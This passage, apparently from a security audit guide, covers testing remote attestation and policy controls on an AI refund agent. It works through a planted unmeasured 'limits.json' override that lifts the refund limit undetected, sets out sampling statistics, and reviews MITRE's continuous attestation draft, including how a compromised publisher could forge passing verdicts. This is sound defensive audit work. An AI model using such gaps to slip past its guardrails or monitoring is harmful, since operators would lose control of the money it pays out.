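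Each test must leave everything else valid, so that only one check can be responsible for the rejection. Changing 200 to 900 alters one byte and leaves a file that the engine can read. Deleting a bracket also alters one byte, but the engine would reject the damaged file even if the shop had no verifier. For the same reason, the older policy needs a quote with a new nonce, and the replayed quote should describe the current policy.

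After changing the limit to 900, the auditor should request an 800-euro refund to a test account and check whether the money is transferred. For the verifier outage, the auditor also has to wait for the agent's credentials to expire. If they last 60 minutes, an agent that still pays after 30 minutes is working as designed, but it should no longer be able to pay after 61.

To test how the verifier handles a revoked key, the auditor enrols a spare server, confirms that it passes, asks the organisation to remove it from the inventory, and times how long the verifier keeps accepting it. The manufacturer's revocation list needs a separate test, using a certificate already on that list, because a verifier can have an up-to-date inventory but an old copy of the manufacturer's list.

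The auditor can look for refunds that bypassed the gateway by comparing the number the provider lists for a session with the number in the session's transcript. The sample record in *TRACE v0.1* contains the number of tool calls in a session and a hash of their transcript. If the provider lists four refunds and the transcript contains three, one refund bypassed the gateway.

Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations*, provide a good model for such tests. They built a system that filters email passing from a restricted network to a more open one. After recording the measurements of a clean start, they altered each measured start-up item in turn, including the boot loader, the kernel and the rules for Linux's file measurement. Each time, the TPM blocked the system from using its evidence-signing key. They also replaced the filtering programs and their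 configuration files with malicious versions, and the system detected every change that was still in place when it measured the files.

Thomas and colleagues argue that their system would reject replayed and forged evidence, but they did not try either attack. The argument about replay depends on the verifier comparing nonces, so an auditor should test a replay attack. They also showed that an attacker who controls the kernel can disable Linux's file measurement. The attacker could then replace a measuring program with one that always reports acceptable results. They state that their design excludes such attackers, and an audit report should state its own exclusions as plainly.

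Trail of Bits concluded that negative tests could have caught many of the faults it found in WhatsApp's service.

### A worked audit with a planted fault

An organisation can test its audit programme by having the lead auditor plant a fault in a copy of the system without telling the other auditors.

In this copy, the Cedar rule compares each refund with a threshold that the gateway supplies, because the shop plans to have different limits in different countries. The approved `gateway_settings.json` sets the threshold at 200 euros. But before each refund, the gateway also looks for `/var/lib/gateway/limits.json` and, if that file exists, uses the number in it instead.

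A developer might add such a feature for testing and forget to remove it. The approved hash of the gateway's code covers the lines that check for the extra file but not the number in the file. The file does not exist when the audit starts. It is also outside the policy folder, so the manifest does not list it, the loader does not detect it, and the shop's rules for Linux's file measurement do not select it.

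| Test | Result | Does it find the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| One changed byte in the settings file | The verifier rejects the server | No, the altered file is a measured one |
| An older signed version | The verifier rejects the server | No, the extra file has no version |
| A replayed quote | The verifier rejects the quote | No, the nonce check works whatever the threshold is |
| Blocking switched off | The verifier rejects the server | No, the switch is in the measured settings file |
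| The verifier is down | Refunds stop when the credential expires | No, the credential expires whatever the threshold is |
| A reload in mid-session | The server measures the new policy, and the verifier rejects it | No, the auditor replaced a listed file |
| A revoked key | The verifier rejects the quote | No, the key has no connection with the threshold |
| The refund tool reached directly | The payment system refuses | No, the fault is inside the gateway |
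| A setting outside the measured files | The agent pays 1,900 euros | Yes |

An ordinary test of the limit would also miss the fault, because the gateway correctly refuses an auditor's request for 201 euros even when `limits.json` does not exist.

The last test works only if the auditor knows that the gateway looks for `limits.json`. The auditor can find this out with Linux's `strace` tool, which lists every file a program tries to open, including files that do not exist. A list of successfully opened files would omit `limits.json`, as would Linux's measurement list.

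Suppose the trace contains 412 file names. The measured disk image accounts for 405 of them and the manifest for four. The remaining three are a time-zone file, a file of network addresses and `limits.json`. The auditor changes each one and requests a refund. Changing the time zone does not affect the limit. A false network address sends the gateway to the wrong machine, but the gateway rejects that machine's certificate. When the auditor creates `limits.json` containing the number 2,000, the agent pays the 1,900 euros. A quote taken afterwards still contains the approved measurements and passes every check.

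A trace shows only what a program did while the trace was running. If the gateway looked for the file only on the first day of each month, a trace on the tenth would not record the lookup. The auditor should also search the source code for every place where the gateway opens a file, reads an environment variable or makes a network connection.

Reporting that the system passed eight of nine tests, or 89 percent, would be misleading because the insider needs only one broken link. The best repair is to delete the feature and put any national limits in the signed settings file. The auditor should then repeat the trace on the new gateway and rerun the failed test.

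### What 60 clean machines show

A company with 2,000 servers might ask the auditor to trace a random sample. Suppose the auditor examines 60 and finds no fault. If a fraction p of all the servers is faulty, the chance that 60 random servers are all clean is about (1 − p)⁶⁰. The highest fault rate that a clean sample leaves plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

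(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

If about 4.9 percent of the servers (97 of them) were faulty, a sample of 60 would still come out clean one time in 20. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives a quick approximation of that fault rate, in this case 5 percent. To rule out a fault rate above 1 percent with the same confidence, the auditor would need a clean sample of 299 servers.

The calculation assumes that the test always detects a fault. If it detects only 80 percent of faults, the upper limit rises to about 6.1 percent. If it cannot detect the fault at all, a larger sample does not help. The planted fault is in the gateway's code, so all 2,000 servers would have it, and changing one byte of the policy on each would never reveal it. For faults in the design, the auditor should run more kinds of test on one machine of each type rather than repeat the same test on more machines.

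Random sampling is also weak against an insider who alters a single server and sends the friend's refund through it. A sample of 60 has a 3 percent chance of including that server. If the insider learns the sample in advance, the chance may be zero, so the auditor should choose the servers at random just before the test.

With attestation, an auditor can check every server for this kind of substitution, because software can request and compare 2,000 quotes without anyone visiting a machine. The auditor can also search the provider's complete list for refunds above 200 euros. Sampling is better reserved for work that takes a person's time, such as tracing programs or inspecting hardware.

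### MITRE's draft framework

An audit lasts a few weeks, so the organization also needs checks that run for the rest of the year. Spina, Warner and colleagues (2026) propose a general design for these checks in *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments*. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, released the draft for review on July 16. The companies Fr0ntierX and Invary helped write it.

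The draft sorts evidence into three layers. The platform layer covers the hardware, its firmware and the start-up measurements. The image layer covers the software and files that the machine loads. The runtime layer covers changes to the kernel in memory, the programs that run and the connections they make. If any active layer fails, the machine is no longer trusted.

Of the draft's AI-specific controls, the most relevant to the refund agent requires hashing system prompts, filter rules and safety policies as they load. Spina and colleagues recommend keeping these in separate files, because rules written into a program are covered only by the hash of the whole container. Model weights can exceed 100 gigabytes, so the draft avoids hashing them at start-up and relies on encryption that reveals any alteration when the machine decrypts them. The operator signs a list of permitted sources for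 documents that a model looks up, and the runtime layer flags or blocks connections to others. The draft leaves gradual changes in a model's answers to outside monitoring tools.

These controls would probably miss the planted fault. The image layer checks the files the operator has listed and looks for unlisted programs, but `limits.json` is neither listed nor a program. The runtime layer would detect only an approved gateway making its usual connections. MITRE's *Threat Model* (2026) acknowledges a similar gap for attacks that change only data in memory, such as a flag that marks someone as an administrator, and leaves these to better software. Changing a refund limit from 200 to 2,000 in memory is the same kind of attack.

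An overall pass can also mean less than it seems to. If an operator uses only the platform layer, the other layers do not count towards the verdict, and the server can pass with any refund policy. The runtime layer also has an "alert" verdict for operators who are still learning what normal behaviour looks like, and a server with an alert keeps its access. The auditor should therefore record which layers are active and whether the runtime layer is still in this learning mode.

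#### How often to check

By default, the draft has the machine collect runtime evidence every 60 seconds. If reports stop, trust should end after two intervals, or 120 seconds. Credentials that depend on the verdict should last at most two or three intervals, or 120 to 180 seconds. This is much stricter than cMCP's default of 24 hours.

Such frequent checks appear practical. In the email system that Thomas and colleagues built, a full check took 5.48 seconds on average, nearly all of it spent examining the kernel. The system processed 1.3 percent fewer messages when a check ran every 15 seconds.

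The draft also recommends letting an authorised party, such as an auditor, request an immediate check.

#### A reporting program that lies

Spina and colleagues place the verifier inside the protected machine or next to it, so that raw evidence, which may include gigabytes of kernel memory, does not have to leave. A separate program called the publisher sends the verdicts to the relying party, such as the shop's payment service. An insider who takes over the publisher could suppress a failure, resend an old pass or change a fail to a pass.

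The draft has three defences against this. The publisher lacks the hardware's keys, so it cannot forge hardware evidence. The payment service treats prolonged silence as a failure. A public log is supposed to expose any difference between the verifier's verdicts and what the publisher sent.

The defence against a machine that stops reporting is sound if the payment service runs its own timer. The draft also asks the publisher to announce a failure when this happens, but a dishonest publisher would not do so.

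The other two defences have gaps. The payment service receives verdicts instead of raw evidence, and the publisher signs each verdict with its own key. The draft refers to signed verdicts, but its overview of keys lists none for the verifier. Unless the shop adds a verifier key and the payment service checks its signatures, a publisher could change a fail to a pass and sign the result correctly. The log would reveal this only if verdicts reached it without passing through the publisher, and the draft does not specify such a route.

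The auditor can test both cases. One test stops the publisher and waits 120 seconds. The other makes the publisher sign a passing result for a server that failed. The payment service should refuse refunds in both tests.

A verifier with altered rules could approve anything, so Spina and colleagues recommend measuring the rules a verifier loads in the same way as guardrail files. Someone outside the machine has to compare the resulting hash with the approved one, because a verifier with altered rules could approve its own hash too.

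#### What the draft assumes

MITRE assumes that nobody has stolen the signing keys, that the relying party's system is secure, and that the customer's policy is correct. These assumptions are reasonable for a technical design, but the auditor has to test them, since the shop's insider may have changed the limit before anyone signed the policy. MITRE's *Compliance Control Mapping Methodology* (2026), which links attestation evidence to requirements in security standards, states that the result is not a certification. The mapping leaves out procedures that depend on people, such as staff training and access management, so it would not reveal a careless approval.

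The auditor should also test whether an attacker can divert connections, since the draft's treatment of this problem needs a practical check. According to Spina and colleagues, researchers have proved that attestation resists diversion if the server sends its evidence after setting up the encrypted connection. But every method that the TU Dresden researchers tested failed to prevent diversion, and it is unclear from SC Media's report whether they tested the one that the draft describes as safe. The auditor should put a second machine between the payment service and the agent's server, forward the genuine evidence, and try to take over the connection. Many companies also have a load balancer that decrypts traffic before passing it on, which, according to the draft, breaks the tie between the evidence and the connection that the client sees.

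MITRE accepted comments until August 31, 2026, and planned to use them in the next revision. No later version appears to have come out by early December. *MITRE's New Continuous Remote Attestation Framework for the AI Era* (Rogers, 2026) praises the approach, but Rogers is the chief executive of Invary, which helped write the draft and sells runtime checks. The project has not yet tested its defences on a reference implementation, so the draft is more useful to an auditor as a source of questions than as a standard to certify against.

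### When to repeat the audit

The audit report should list the hashes of the loader, engine, gateway and verifier that the auditor tested, along with the verifier's rules. Its conclusions apply only while the servers use those versions. If the verifier starts accepting a new gateway, the earlier trace no longer shows which files the gateway reads.

A routine change to the refund limit does not need a new audit if it goes through the same approval process and changes only a number in a measured file. The shop can run the one-byte and older-version tests automatically with each new policy. Other changes call for part of the programme:

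| What changed | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The loader, engine or gateway | The trace and all tests of coverage, same bytes, match and currency |
| The verifier or key service | All tests of the gate, match, currency and key |
| A tool, payment credential or network route | The mediation tests |
| The approvers, signing rules or HSM | The approval tests |
| The type of server or its firmware | The key tests and a new set of firmware reference values |
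| A leaked key or newly disclosed hardware flaw | The key tests, plus a review of old evidence that relied on the affected hardware |

The shop should also repeat the whole programme after an unexplained failure, or if the provider's list contains a refund that the policy should have blocked. Even without a known change, a full audit once a year is sensible for an agent that pays out money, because these triggers depend on somebody noticing and reporting a change, and the insider will not report adding `limits.json`.
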